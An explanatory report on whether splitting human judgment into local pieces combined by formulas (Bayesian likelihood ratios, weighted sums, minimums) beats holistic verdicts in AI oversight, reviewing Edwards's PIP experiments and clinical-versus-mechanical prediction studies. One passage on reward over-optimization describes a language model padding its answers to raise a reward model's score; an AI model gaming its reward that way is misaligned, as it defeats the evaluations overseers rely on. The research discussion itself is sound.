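# Splitting Human Judgment into Pieces for a Machine to Combine: Does It Beat an Overall Verdict in AI Oversight?

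## The question, and how a split judgment is put back together

People who build or use an AI system have to judge its work to test the system, decide whether to act on an answer, and train later versions. They can judge a short answer to an easy question at a glance, but long or technical work is harder. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system whether a dam's spillway can carry an extreme flood, and gets back a sixty-page hydrological analysis concluding that the spillway can. She can read the whole analysis and give one verdict, or she can judge small pieces, such as whether a cited rainfall figure appears in its source, and let a formula combine her answers into a verdict.

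A local judgment is a person's answer about one small part of what she is judging. A holistic judgment is her single verdict after looking at everything. A combination rule is the formula that turns local judgments into an overall verdict. The question is when local judgments and a combination rule give better verdicts than a holistic judgment does.

Human verdicts also shape AI systems through training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores AI outputs. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

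The usual raw material is a comparison. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The reward model assigns each answer a number, r, and in the standard version (the Bradley-Terry model) the gap between the numbers gives the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 73 percent. If the person picked A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picked B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to shrink the total penalty over a large set of comparisons. Each comparison is a holistic judgment, one choice between two whole answers. Developers can also collect judgments of single steps or qualities, but then they need a rule for combining them.

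### Multiplying, adding, or taking the worst

One rule comes from probability theory. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, sets it out for a system, PIP, in which people estimate the weight of each piece of evidence and a computer does the rest. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis A after a piece of evidence D:

P(A|D) = P(D|A) × P(A) / P(D)

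Write the same line for a rival hypothesis B and divide one by the other. P(D) cancels, which leaves

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds between the hypotheses after the evidence. The term in the first brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. The last term is the prior odds. With several pieces of evidence, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by all the likelihood ratios.

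Let A be the claim that the dam analysis contains an error that overturns its conclusion, and B the claim that it does not. The engineer starts at odds of 1 to 4 on A. The cited rainfall figure is missing from its source, which she thinks is eight times as probable under A as under B. A unit conversion checks out, which she thinks is half as probable under A as under B. A rerun of one calculation gives a different number, which she thinks is four times as probable under A as under B. The product of the three ratios is 8 × ½ × 4 = 16, and multiplying by the starting odds gives 16 × ¼ = 4. The odds are now 4 to 1 that the analysis is wrong, a probability of 80 percent. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the sum is −2 + 3 − 1 + 2 = 2, and 2² = 4.

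A ratio of 1 does not change the odds, so irrelevant evidence has no effect. The order of the checks does not matter either. But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that for someone who knows which hypothesis is true, learning one piece does not change the probability of another. Otherwise, the product can be too high or too low.

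A weighted sum needs no probabilities. The person scores each part on a common scale, and the formula multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five imaginary job candidates, scored on cognitive ability, conscientiousness, life history and an interview. One candidate scores 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 4, and another scores 4, 4, 3.5 and 2. With equal weights, the second candidate wins by 13.5 to 13. If ability and interview count double, the first wins by 20.5 to 19.5. The local judgments are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weights decides which of the two candidates ranks higher.

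The minimum sets the overall score equal to the score of the worst part. If a grader gives nine steps of a ten-step proof a 0.95 chance of being correct and the other step a 0.2 chance, the average is 0.875, which looks like a good proof, but the minimum is 0.2. With a sum, or a product of likelihood ratios, strong parts can make up for weak ones. This suits judging job candidates but not proofs, because one false step can leave the conclusion unproven even if every other step is sound.

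### Who does the combining

This report distinguishes three arrangements. In a *computed verdict*, the person judges the parts and a machine combines them. In an *itemized verdict*, the person judges the parts and then gives the overall verdict herself. In a *plain verdict*, she gives only the overall verdict.

Suppose plain verdicts are right 60 percent of the time, itemized verdicts 70 percent and computed verdicts 75 percent. An experimenter who compared only computed with plain verdicts would credit the formula with 15 points, but 10 of those came from making the person look at every part, a gain that a paper checklist would also have produced. Only comparing computed with itemized verdicts isolates the 5 points that the formula adds.

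*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 article by Dawes, describes a study by Hillel Einhorn that makes this comparison. Expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the coded features did predict survival when a regression combined them. The doctors had noticed useful information that their overall ratings didn't reflect. However, the regression had an advantage because it took its weights from actual survival times.

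Meijer and colleagues also describe two mixed arrangements, which go back to the psychologist Jack Sawyer. In mechanical synthesis, the person's overall impression enters the formula as one more score. In holistic synthesis, the formula runs first and the person may then change the result. Meijer and colleagues report that adding the impression generally neither helps nor hurts accuracy unless it gets a high weight. They expect overrides to reduce accuracy somewhat but increase acceptance. An AI overseer who can overrule a computed score is using holistic synthesis.

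### The older dispute over formulas and experts

Psychologists have debated this since well before AI, as clinical versus mechanical prediction. "Clinical" means that a person combines the information in her head, and "mechanical" means that a fixed rule combines it. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in a 1954 book, and in essentially all of them the statistical method did at least as well as the expert.

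Sawyer's 1966 review separated measuring from combining. A person can do the measuring, by rating an interview for example, while a formula does the combining. Human insight can therefore enter the formula as a score, so the objection that a formula has no room for it misses much of the dispute. For example, in a 1941 study described by Grove and Meehl, Wittman built a scale to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. It used 30 variables rated from social histories and psychiatric examinations. Some of the variables were highly interpretive, and the weights were also based on judgment. The scale was right for 90 percent of the patients who went into remission and 85 percent of those who did not improve, compared with 52 and 49 percent for the psychiatric staff.

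Dawes found that the formula can be crude. In five data sets, he compared judges with sums that weighted every variable equally, and the sums correlated better with the true outcome in all five. In one of them, a graduate admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, compared with .48 for an equal-weight sum of test score, college grades and the college's selectivity. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students. Even random weights with the correct sign did as well as the judges or better on average. Dawes concluded that people are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it.

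Dawes's result matters for AI oversight because there are often no known outcomes from which to estimate the best weights. The result holds only if each variable relates to the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others, and if the variables are put on a common scale before they are added. The second condition may explain why Grove and Meehl found that plain sums of raw scores did less well than weighted formulas, which gave the best results.

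In their own tally of 136 studies, the formula was clearly ahead of the expert in 64, about equal in 64, and behind in 8. "Clearly ahead" meant a gap on the order of 60 percent correct against 50. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full analysis, puts the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10 percent. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, which makes the ties more favorable to the formula and the 8 losses weaker evidence against it.

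The tightest comparison of the two ways of combining comes from hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. Each study had to apply both methods to the same applicant data and check both against the same outcome, and the formula could never use information the experts lacked. A formula fitted to one group usually predicts a little worse in the next, so the analysis corrects for this in two ways. The "long-run" column below estimates how well the formula would do with weights refined on ample data, and the "new group" column estimates how well the existing weights would do on new applicants.

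| Outcome predicted | Samples | Expert's correlation | Formula, long-run | Formula, new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues put the gain at more than 50 percent, using the long-run figure. The stricter figure gives about 43 percent, which is still large. For advancement and for the non-grade academic outcomes, the stricter estimate shows no advantage. In one small sample of 38 graduate students, the faculty's ratings did better than the formula, .74 to .54.

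These studies come close to comparing computed with itemized verdicts, since the experts could generally see the scores. Unlike in AI oversight, many of the scores came from tests rather than human judgment.

Kuncel and colleagues think experts predict less well than formulas mainly because experts are inconsistent. A judge gives the same fact more weight for one applicant than for another, and these variations are mostly noise. A formula fitted to a judge's own past verdicts usually predicts better than the judge does. If inconsistency is the main cause, averaging several people's verdicts should also help, because it removes noise too. Kuncel and colleagues recommend it.

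### What "better" can mean

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy, or how well a verdict matches a known truth. In AI oversight the truth may be unavailable, and other qualities of a verdict then substitute for accuracy or compete with it.

A judge is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that 80 percent of the answers they call 80 percent likely to be right are right. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, review experiments in which people revised their opinions less than Bayes's theorem prescribes in some tasks, a tendency known as conservatism. People revised them too much in other tasks, where the evidence was itself an inference from unreliable reports, and outside certain Bayesian tasks they were generally overconfident. A combination rule can also rank answers well without producing calibrated probabilities.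 To convert a weighted sum of 22 into a probability, someone has to check how often answers with that score are right.

Agreement between raters is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A formula returns the same verdict whenever the local judgments are the same, but two raters can still make different local judgments, or agree and both be wrong.

Grove and Meehl count a tie as a win for the formula, because a formula is generally cheaper than an expert's time. That holds when the scores already exist. But the engineer with sixty pages has to make every local judgment herself, and two hundred small checks may take her far longer than one careful reading, so a tie would favor the holistic verdict.

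The last meaning is whether a score stays valid when a model is trained to raise it, a question that hardly arises in the older literature. A hiring formula predicts the performance of people who mostly did not shape themselves to fit it, whereas a language model is trained to raise the reward model's score. Lambert describes that score as at best a proxy for the real objective, which makes the process prone to over-optimization, where the score keeps rising but the quality it stood for does not. In one familiar case, a reward model that favors long answers will produce a language model that pads its answers. Splitting the judgment could help if separate checks leave the model fewer ways to gain credit without improving its answers. It could also do harm, because a fixed list of parts and weights is a fixed target, and whatever the list omits earns no reward.

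## The war-warning experiment that compared machine and human combination

Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposed PIP in 1962 as a way to run military warning centers. These centers receive radar returns, agents' reports and photographs, most of which are only weak evidence about whether an attack is coming. Edwards wanted experts to estimate the likelihood ratio of each item and a computer to multiply the ratios.

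*A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)* (Kaplan and Newman, 1963) states the proposal's two assumptions, that people can learn to judge how well a single uncertain item fits a hypothesis and that they are worse at deciding what many such items add up to. Edwards had evidence for the second. He and Lawrence Phillips drew poker chips from a bag that held, for example, either 60 percent blue chips and 40 percent red or the reverse, and people estimated the probability of each bag as the draws came in. When blue led red by 25 chips, people put the probability of the mostly blue bag between 0.80 and 0.90, although by Bayes's theorem it was above 0.9999.

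Edwards divides a full decision into 13 steps, and PIP covers only two of them. People still have to supply the hypotheses, because the formula can only evaluate the ones it is given. A commander can overrule a result that looks absurd to him, though Edwards hoped that he seldom would. The experts also have a lot of work to do, since with five hypotheses and 100 items they must give the computer 400 likelihood ratios.

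### The world of 1975

To test the idea, Edwards and his colleagues invented a world. Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968), in *Probabilistic information processing systems*, later published the experiment in a journal, but the 1966 report to the Air Force describes it at length. The year is 1975. NATO has collapsed, Europe is a shaky confederation, China is expansionist, and Japan is rich and has no army. A 50-page history made six hypotheses about the next 30 days plausible:

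- Russia and China attack North America.
- Russia attacks the European confederation.
- Russia attacks the United Arab Republic.
- China attacks Japan.
- Some other major conflict breaks out.
- Peace continues.

The team wrote 777 items of data: 240 reports from an early-warning radar system, 250 from intelligence and 287 from photographic satellites. One intelligence item is an estimate, based on the output of parachute factories and boot shops, that Soviet paratroop units have grown by about 20 percent in eight months. One satellite item describes two squadrons of submarines leaving Vladivostok, with the comment that this is probably a routine exercise. No item could settle the question, and the team tried to write the items so that they could appear in any order without contradiction. The team drew on these items to assemble 18 scenarios of 60 items each.

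The operators were male students with at least a B average. Seventy-five began about ten hours of training on the invented world and its sensors, and Edwards kept the 36 with the best scores on a hard two-hour examination. He assigned ten each to PIP, POP and a third system called PEP, and six to a fourth called PUP. Two PIP operators later left, leaving 34. Each operator trained for about six more hours on his own system, then worked through one scenario per session, typically in 80 to 90 minutes.

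### Why the operators estimated ratios

The team had planned to ask PIP operators for P(D|H), the probability of each item under each hypothesis. Six of the experimenters tried this on all 777 items and found they could not do it, because the probabilities depended on irrelevant details. For example, one item said that the cake at a diplomatic reception carried a flag surrounded by candied flowers. If it had said candied edelweiss, it would have been less probable under every hypothesis, although the kind of flower has no bearing on war.

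Likelihood ratios avoid this problem. Suppose the probability of candied flowers is 1 in 100 whether or not war is coming, and the probability of candied edelweiss is 1 in 10,000 whether or not war is coming. The likelihood ratio is 1 in both cases, and Bayes's theorem uses only the ratio. People also find the ratio easier to think about, because they can ask first which hypothesis makes the item more likely and then how many times more likely.

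Six hypotheses form 15 pairs, but five well-chosen ratios determine the rest. The operators therefore compared each kind of war with peace, and for each comparison they had to pretend that these were the only two possibilities. They had the most trouble with "Some other major conflict". An item's probability under a catch-all hypothesis depends on which of the possibilities it covers are themselves probable, and Edwards had to explain this at length. The engineer checking the dam analysis would face the same difficulty, because "The analysis contains an error that overturns its conclusion" covers many different errors, and a missing rainfall figure is much more probable under some of them than under others.

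### Four ways to judge the same items

After every item, all four groups gave five answers, each comparing a different kind of war with peace. They started each scenario at odds of 5 to 1 for peace in every comparison.

PIP operators set five levers to the likelihood ratios of the current item. A screen showed them what that item alone would imply starting from even odds, but they never saw the accumulated odds. POP operators used the same levers to state the posterior odds on all the evidence so far. They left the levers in place between items and adjusted them as each new item arrived, and their screen always showed their current opinion.

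Edwards meant PEP to resemble existing practice, in which a commander looks at the data and decides what to do. After each item, the operator named a fair price for an insurance policy that would pay 100 if a particular war broke out and nothing if peace held. The price implies a probability, so a price of 16.7 matches the starting odds. PUP operators stated the probability of war directly. Both groups wrote on paper and had no display.

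Everyone looked at every item, so the experiment comes closer to comparing computed verdicts with itemized ones than with plain ones, though only PIP operators stated what each item was worth. The POP apparatus did the operators' multiplying, as the computer did for PIP. Its levers ran along logarithmic scales, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so moving a lever by the distance that stands for 2 to 1 doubled the odds wherever the lever had stood before. Edwards admitted that leaving the levers in place was closer to the spirit of PIP, but he saw no other reasonable way to run the group, since operators would otherwise have remembered or noted down their last answers. Any gap between PIP and POP therefore needs an explanation other than slips in arithmetic. One possible explanation is that people move a lever less when they can see the odds it already shows.

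### PIP's odds moved much further

Edwards averaged the final odds within each group and plotted the PIP group's averages against those of the other three groups. The groups agreed closely on which wars the evidence favored but differed in how far it moved their odds.

| System | Correlation with PIP's final odds | Slope against PIP | 1 ÷ slope | Likelihood ratios beyond 2 to 1, per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
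| PIP | – | – | – | 105 |
| POP | .895 | .422 | 2.4 | 16 |
| PUP | .885 | .388 | 2.6 | 14 |
| PEP | .856 | .273 | 3.7 | 10 |

The slopes are on a logarithmic scale, so if PIP's odds in two cases differed by a factor of 100, POP's typically differed by a factor of 7 and PEP's by 3.5. Edwards used the fitted lines to calculate the odds of war to peace that each group would give at various levels of PIP's odds.

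| PIP | POP | PUP | PEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99:1 | 4.0:1 | 4.6:1 | 1.9:1 |
| 19:1 | 2.0:1 | 2.4:1 | 1.2:1 |
| 1:1 | 1:1.7 | 1:1.3 | 1:1.9 |
| 1:5 | 1:3.4 | 1:2.4 | 1:2.9 |
| 1:19 | 1:6.0 | 1:4.0 | 1:4.2 |
| 1:99 | 1:11.9 | 1:7.7 | 1:6.6 |

In the top row, the probability of war is 99 percent under PIP, 80 percent under POP and about 66 percent under PEP. A government might well respond differently to each of these numbers. But the plots only cover PIP odds up to about 10 to 1 for war, so the top two rows extrapolate the lines beyond the cases in the experiment.

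Edwards describes PIP's advantage over PEP as fourfold in one place, fivefold in another and "close to 400 percent" in a third. The fitted slopes imply an advantage of 3.7 times over PEP and 2.4 times over POP. Even these figures somewhat overstate the difference in responsiveness, because the fitted slope falls below the ratio of the spreads when two sets of numbers correlate imperfectly. Measured by spread, PIP's final log odds varied 3.1 times as much as PEP's and 2.1 times as much as POP's. The gap is still much larger than the 10 or 20 percent the experimenters had hoped for.

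PIP also leaned toward peace. In cases where POP ended where it began, at 5 to 1 for peace, the fitted line puts PIP at 12.4 to 1 for peace. The corresponding figures are 32.8 to 1 for PUP and 35.5 to 1 for PEP. Edwards could not tell whether PIP was biased toward peace or the others were biased toward war, because the invented world had no right answer to compare them with.

A small number of judgments produced most of the gap. Each operator made 5,400 judgments, and in at least 90 percent of them, operators in every group treated the item as nearly meaningless, giving a likelihood ratio between 1.1 to 1 and 1 to 1.1. The PIP operators differed mainly in that they gave moderate ratios more often, including six to ten times as many beyond 2 to 1 as the other groups, even though they had been warned in training that a ratio of 2 to 1 should be rare.

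### Was the more extreme answer the better one?

Edwards interpreted the larger movement as a sign of efficiency. He thought that if several systems eventually reach the same diagnosis, the best is the one that needs the least information to reach it, provided it can change its diagnosis as easily as the others when the evidence starts to favor a different one.

He gave two reasons for not scoring the systems against the truth. The first is that a worse judgment can land closer to the truth by luck. Suppose a coin toss picks one of two bags, one with 70 percent red chips and the other with 70 percent blue. The toss picks the mostly red bag, but five of the first six chips drawn are blue. One person puts the probability of the red bag at 0.45 and another at 0.05. Bayes's theorem gives 0.03, so the second person reasoned better, even though the first gave the correct bag a higher probability.

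The second reason is that in an invented world, the writers could declare that Russia was about to attack, but only their own opinions would connect that declaration to the output of boot shops. A system could then score well by matching the writers' prejudices.

The argument from luck holds only for a single case. Over a hundred such draws, the person who says 0.05 will be close to right about 97 times, and any sensible score will favor him. The argument about invented worlds is stronger and does rule out a simple count of correct answers in this experiment, but it does not show that more extreme odds are better. If every PIP operator had squared his likelihood ratios before entering them, the log odds would have moved twice as far and Edwards's measure would have doubled, although nobody had learned anything more from the items.

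The evidence for his reading comes from outside the experiment. In the poker-chip tasks, where the right answer can be calculated, people's estimates moved too little. If POP operators had the same habit, PIP's larger movements were at least in the right direction. A smaller Michigan experiment, on pairs of letters in people's own writing, also had answers that could be calculated. The closest thing to a check in the war-warning experiment itself is that each of the six scenarios meant to be strongly diagnostic favored the hypothesis its writers had intended, which shows only that the operators read the items much as the writers did.

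The materials also suited PIP, because the writers had tried to keep successive items unrelated to avoid violating conditional independence. The operators found this unnatural and had to imagine a news wire, where one story rarely follows from the last. Edwards called this lack of connection by far the least realistic feature of the experiment and conceded that a system like PIP might be especially well suited to such data. He expected PIP to keep a smaller lead on unfolding stories, and researchers later tested it with dependent evidence.

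The evidence was also weak throughout. Edwards wanted weak evidence because almost any system should do well with good data, but most of the scenarios meant to be mildly diagnostic turned out not to be diagnostic. He concluded that the team had made the evidence too weak and knew little about how the groups would compare on strong evidence. An AI overseer will often see strong evidence, such as a failed test or a fabricated citation. One such item can be more informative than sixty weak hints, and a person who sees it may not need a formula to notice that it matters.

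### Should people who judge the parts see the running verdict?

PIP operators need only the item and the two hypotheses to estimate a likelihood ratio, but they are curious about the combined result. Edwards worried that if the screen showed it to them, they would adjust their ratios until it looked right, and so give an overall verdict indirectly.

In the main experiment, Edwards had already checked whether an operator's reaction to an item depended on the odds just before it. For 28 of the 34 operators the coefficient lay between −0.03 and 0.03, which he found gratifyingly small, and PIP's were the closest to zero. Over 60 items, though, even an effect of that size can add up. If an operator loses 3 percent of his accumulated log odds at each item, he ends a steady run of evidence with about 47 percent of the log odds it justifies, which is not far from POP's slope of 0.422. This is only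 a possible explanation of POP's caution, because Edwards gives the range for all the operators together.

A follow-up experiment tested the worry. Eleven of the original operators learned or relearned the PIP method and worked through nine scenarios, most of them revised to be more diagnostic. Six operators saw the system's running probabilities change as they moved the levers, and five saw only the effect of the current item. The final odds of the two groups correlated at .907. Plotting the first group's odds against the second's gave a slope of 0.647, between 1 for a full PIP and 0.422 for POP.

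With so few people, this result is fragile. In the group that saw the running verdict, the number of likelihood ratios beyond 1.4 to 1 ranged from 2 for one operator to 261 for another, out of 2,700 judgments each. In the other group it ranged from 18 to 210. The operator with 261 was erratic, and his answers to a practice scenario hardly correlated with those he had given in the first experiment. Edwards points out that dropping him would have widened the gap between the groups. But earlier training may also have contributed to that gap. Three of the six operators who saw the verdict had come from POP, where they had practiced small movements, compared with one of the five who did not see it. Those three gave the fewest large ratios in their group. Such large individual differences also matter for the main experiment, which compared separate groups of eight to ten people, or six for PUP.

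Edwards concluded that estimators should not see the running verdict, though he expected the rule to be hard to enforce. There is good reason to follow it whether or not the less responsive answers were worse, because a product of likelihood ratios should count each item of evidence only once. If someone lets the current total influence the next ratio, earlier evidence enters the product a second time or partly cancels itself. The same would apply to a reviewer who marks one step of an AI system's answer while watching an overall score. Reviewers may still need to see the earlier steps to understand the current one, but they don't need to see the total.

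### Bomb reports in Santa Monica

Other laboratories tested PIP on tasks in which the experimenters did know the answer. Kaplan and Newman, at the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica, told 18 students that an enemy was aiming 40 nuclear bombs at only one of three kinds of target (military, industrial or civilian). Each report gave the coordinates of one explosion on a map showing all three kinds. Aim was imperfect, with three levels of error. Every student completed six sessions of 40 reports. In three sessions, students directly estimated the probability that the enemy was aiming at each kind of target. In the other three, they estimated how probable the explosion's location would be if the enemy were aiming at each kind, and a computer applied Bayes's theorem to their estimates.

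These students estimated P(D|H) itself, which the experimenters in Michigan had been unable to do. They could probably do it because every report was a pair of coordinates. No report carried more irrelevant detail than another, so the students could judge mainly by the distance from the target.

Both methods gave the correct strategy the highest probability in every condition. The computed probabilities were higher and leveled off sooner in eight of the nine combinations of target and aiming error. Larger aiming errors lowered the direct estimates but had no apparent effect on the computed ones.

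So the computer's advantage was entirely in confidence, and Kaplan and Newman gave reasons to discount some of it. The students did not have to make their direct estimates add up to 1, and the experimenters rescaled them afterward, so someone who wrote 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 would get 0.54 for the favorite. Students often said they were quite sure and then wrote 0.6 or 0.7. The task was also very easy. With ideal inputs, the probability calculated by Bayes's theorem reached its ceiling of 0.98 by the second report at the two smaller levels of error and by the fourth at the largest.

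Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965), in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity Upon Posterior Probability Estimation*, also objected that the instructions barely told students to draw on all the reports so far, which an intelligent direct estimate requires. That is a little harsh, since the instructions did tell students to use the experience they had gained and let them turn back to earlier answers. But nobody explained how much a tenth report pointing the same way as the first nine should change a student's opinion.

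Later in 1963 Kaplan, Lichtenstein and Newman ran a more complicated version of the bombing task. According to Edwards's report, PIP did slightly worse than direct estimates. The students had apparently judged the reports using a simpler model of the bombing than the one the experimenters had used to generate the reports. If so, the formula was combining judgments based on the wrong model and could not correct them.

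### The Ohio State threat evaluators

The Laboratory of Aviation Psychology at Ohio State University built a larger simulation around an eight-man team watching the forces of an imaginary aggressor. *An Application of Bayes Theorem as a Hypothesis-Selection Aid* (Southard, Schum and Briggs, 1964) compared the team's main decision maker with a version of Bayes's theorem. He had descriptions of the conditional probabilities and did not need to estimate them, and the formula did significantly better than he did. A second study, *Subject Control Over a Bayesian Hypothesis-Selection Aid in a Complex Information-Processing System* (Southard, Schum and Briggs, 1964), gave the decision maker increasing control over the formula. Over 240 trials, his own estimates were about as accurate as the formula's, and by the end they were slightly better. He also became much less conservative with practice,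 but the study tested only one decision maker.

Schum and colleagues then ran two experiments with four evaluators each. The enemy built up its forces in clusters, and each cluster served one of eight strategies. Other team members described every cluster by 25 attributes, such as the number of air squadrons supporting it, and gave probabilities where they were unsure. The evaluators estimated the probability of each strategy directly. In every session they also filled in the table that the formula used, which had 824 conditional probabilities, one for each possible state of each attribute under each strategy. If the description gave a 70 percent chance of two air squadrons and a 30 percent chance of some other number, the formula calculated the result for each possibility and averaged the results with those weights. At the next session the evaluators learned which strategies had been true.

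The first experiment lasted 30 four-hour sessions. The evaluators' first choice was right in 339 of 716 judgments, or 47 percent. The formula, using the evaluators' own tables, was right in 387, or 54 percent, a statistically significant difference. In three of four comparisons, the formula did better than the evaluator whose table it used. The evaluators and the formula did not differ significantly in the average probability they assigned to the true strategy. The formula was ahead on that measure until about session 15, when the evaluators caught up.

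A questionnaire suggests that the formula's advantage came from using all 25 attributes every time. After 28 sessions, two of the evaluators were still ignoring at least 8 attributes, and the formula's advantage was largest over these two. One of the better evaluators used as many as 23. A checklist that made the weaker evaluators consider every attribute might have closed part of the gap without a formula.

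In the second experiment, Schum and colleagues degraded the reconnaissance data in two stages. They expected the formula's lead to grow as the data got worse. Each cell below shows correct first choices out of 240.

| Quality of data | People | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| High | 149 | 139 |
| Intermediate | 136 | 125 |
| Low | 121 | 136 |
| Total | 406 | 400 |

The totals are effectively equal. The formula did better on the worst data, as predicted, but the change across the three levels was not statistically significant. On the other measure, the people did significantly better. On average, they gave the true strategy a probability about 5 percentage points higher than the formula did.

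Schum and colleagues read this second result as excessive certainty, and the way the measure is calculated supports that reading. Suppose an evaluator thinks one strategy has a 60 percent chance and another 40 percent. If he reports those numbers, he can expect the probability he gives to the truth to average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If he writes 1.0 for his favorite, he can expect it to average 0.60. Exaggerating therefore raises his expected average, and nobody penalized evaluators for being confidently wrong.

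The Ohio State experimenters called people overconfident when they gave more extreme answers than the formula, whereas Edwards called PIP efficient when it gave the more extreme answers in Michigan. First choices are a fairer test because exaggeration cannot improve them. The formula's first choices were better than people's in the first Ohio State experiment and equally good in the second. Edwards wrote that three studies published by Schum, Goldstein and Southard in 1966 favored calculated odds over people's estimates, but the 1965 results are more mixed.

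Unlike the Michigan operators, the Ohio State evaluators saw similar events repeatedly, kept counts of which attributes went with which strategies, and regularly learned the right answer. Under those conditions, their conservatism disappeared. Similarly, an AI overseer who checks the same kind of output every day and later learns which outputs failed may gain less from the formula than one who judges unfamiliar work and never learns how it turned out.

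## A test with known answers, and how small errors in the pieces multiply

Lawrence Phillips, one of Edwards's colleagues at Michigan, ran a smaller experiment for his doctoral dissertation, which Edwards included in the 1966 report. People judged whether pairs of letters came from the beginnings or the endings of words in their own writing. Each pair was a piece of evidence, and Phillips knew how strongly it should count because he had the true counts of the pairs.

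His subjects were six men on the editorial staff of Michigan's student newspaper, each of whom had written at least 4,000 words in one term. A computer counted how many of each man's words began with each pair of letters and how many ended with it. The word "hero", for example, added one to the count of *he* at beginnings and one to the count of *ro* at endings. Phillips chose 30 pairs that every editor had used at least ten times in both positions. For each editor, dividing a pair's count at beginnings by its count at endings gives the true likelihood ratio. On average, *th* was about 12 times as common at beginnings as at endings, *he* was ten times as common at endings, and *if* was about equally common at both.

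Each editor first estimated the 30 ratios, saying whether each pair was more common among the beginnings or the endings in his editorials, and how many times more common. Phillips then asked him to imagine one bag holding all his beginnings and another holding all his endings. A coin toss picked a bag, and the editor saw ten pairs drawn from it. After each pair he stated the odds between the two bags, and after the tenth he learned which bag it was. He worked through 40 such sequences and then estimated the 30 ratios again.

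This gave Phillips three sets of odds for the same draws:

- The correct odds, from multiplying the true ratios.
- The computed odds, from multiplying the editor's estimated ratios, as in PIP.
- The direct odds, which the editor stated himself, as in POP.

If the draws are *th*, *or*, *st* and *no*, the true ratios are about 12.25, 0.30, 1.14 and 4.29, and the correct odds are 18 to 1 for the beginnings bag. Any difference between the correct and computed odds comes from misjudging single pairs, and any further difference between the computed and direct odds comes from leaving the combining to the editor. Both the computed and the direct odds came from the same six men, whereas the war-warning experiment compared separate groups.

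The direct odds were far too cautious. For sequences from the beginnings bag, they were about one-twentieth of the correct odds, and for sequences from the endings bag, less than one-thousandth. Phillips also calculated an accuracy ratio, which is the log of a person's odds divided by the log of the correct odds when both start from even odds. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and anything lower is conservative. The editors' ratios were 0.29 for beginnings and 0.08 for endings. With those ratios, evidence that justifies odds of 1,000 to 1 would move a person to only about 7 to 1 for beginnings and 1.7 to 1 for endings.

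The editors' estimates for single pairs were only moderately accurate. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the true ratios averaged 0.50 in the first round and 0.60 in the second. Five of the six editors generally gave ratios too close to 1, while the sixth exaggerated the differences.

Phillips could also work out how much weight an editor had given each pair when stating direct odds, by dividing each answer by the one before it. Most of these implied ratios were close to 1. The editors said they had watched for *th* and *he*, the two pairs in "the", and several reacted to little else. Even so, the implied ratios correlated with the true ones at an average of 0.56, about as well as the explicit estimates did. The comparison slightly favors the implied ratios, because each one averages an editor's reactions to many draws of the same pair. But it suggests that the direct odds were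 wrong less because the editors misjudged which pairs mattered than because they changed their odds far too little.

### The same bias in every piece

Edwards concluded that PIP was far superior to POP and roughly comparable to the correct calculation, but the detailed results are less favorable to PIP. Before Phillips adjusted them, one set of computed odds favored the wrong bag, and another was more extreme than the correct odds. The direct odds were less extreme than the correct odds, but on average they favored the right bag.

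The cause was a bias toward beginnings. An unbiased editor would give a ratio of 1 to a pair that is equally common in both positions, but most of the editors gave a higher one. If an editor's bias multiplies every ratio by the same factor, b, the odds computed from n pairs contain that factor n times, so they are too high by a factor of bⁿ. The table shows each editor's bias in the two rounds and the factor by which it would multiply the odds after ten pairs.

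| Editor | Bias, first round | After ten pairs | Bias, second round | After ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 6.2 | 1.32 | 16 |
| 2 | 3.68 | 455,000 | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 67,000 | 1.72 | 227 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 6.7 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 25 | 1.18 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1 |

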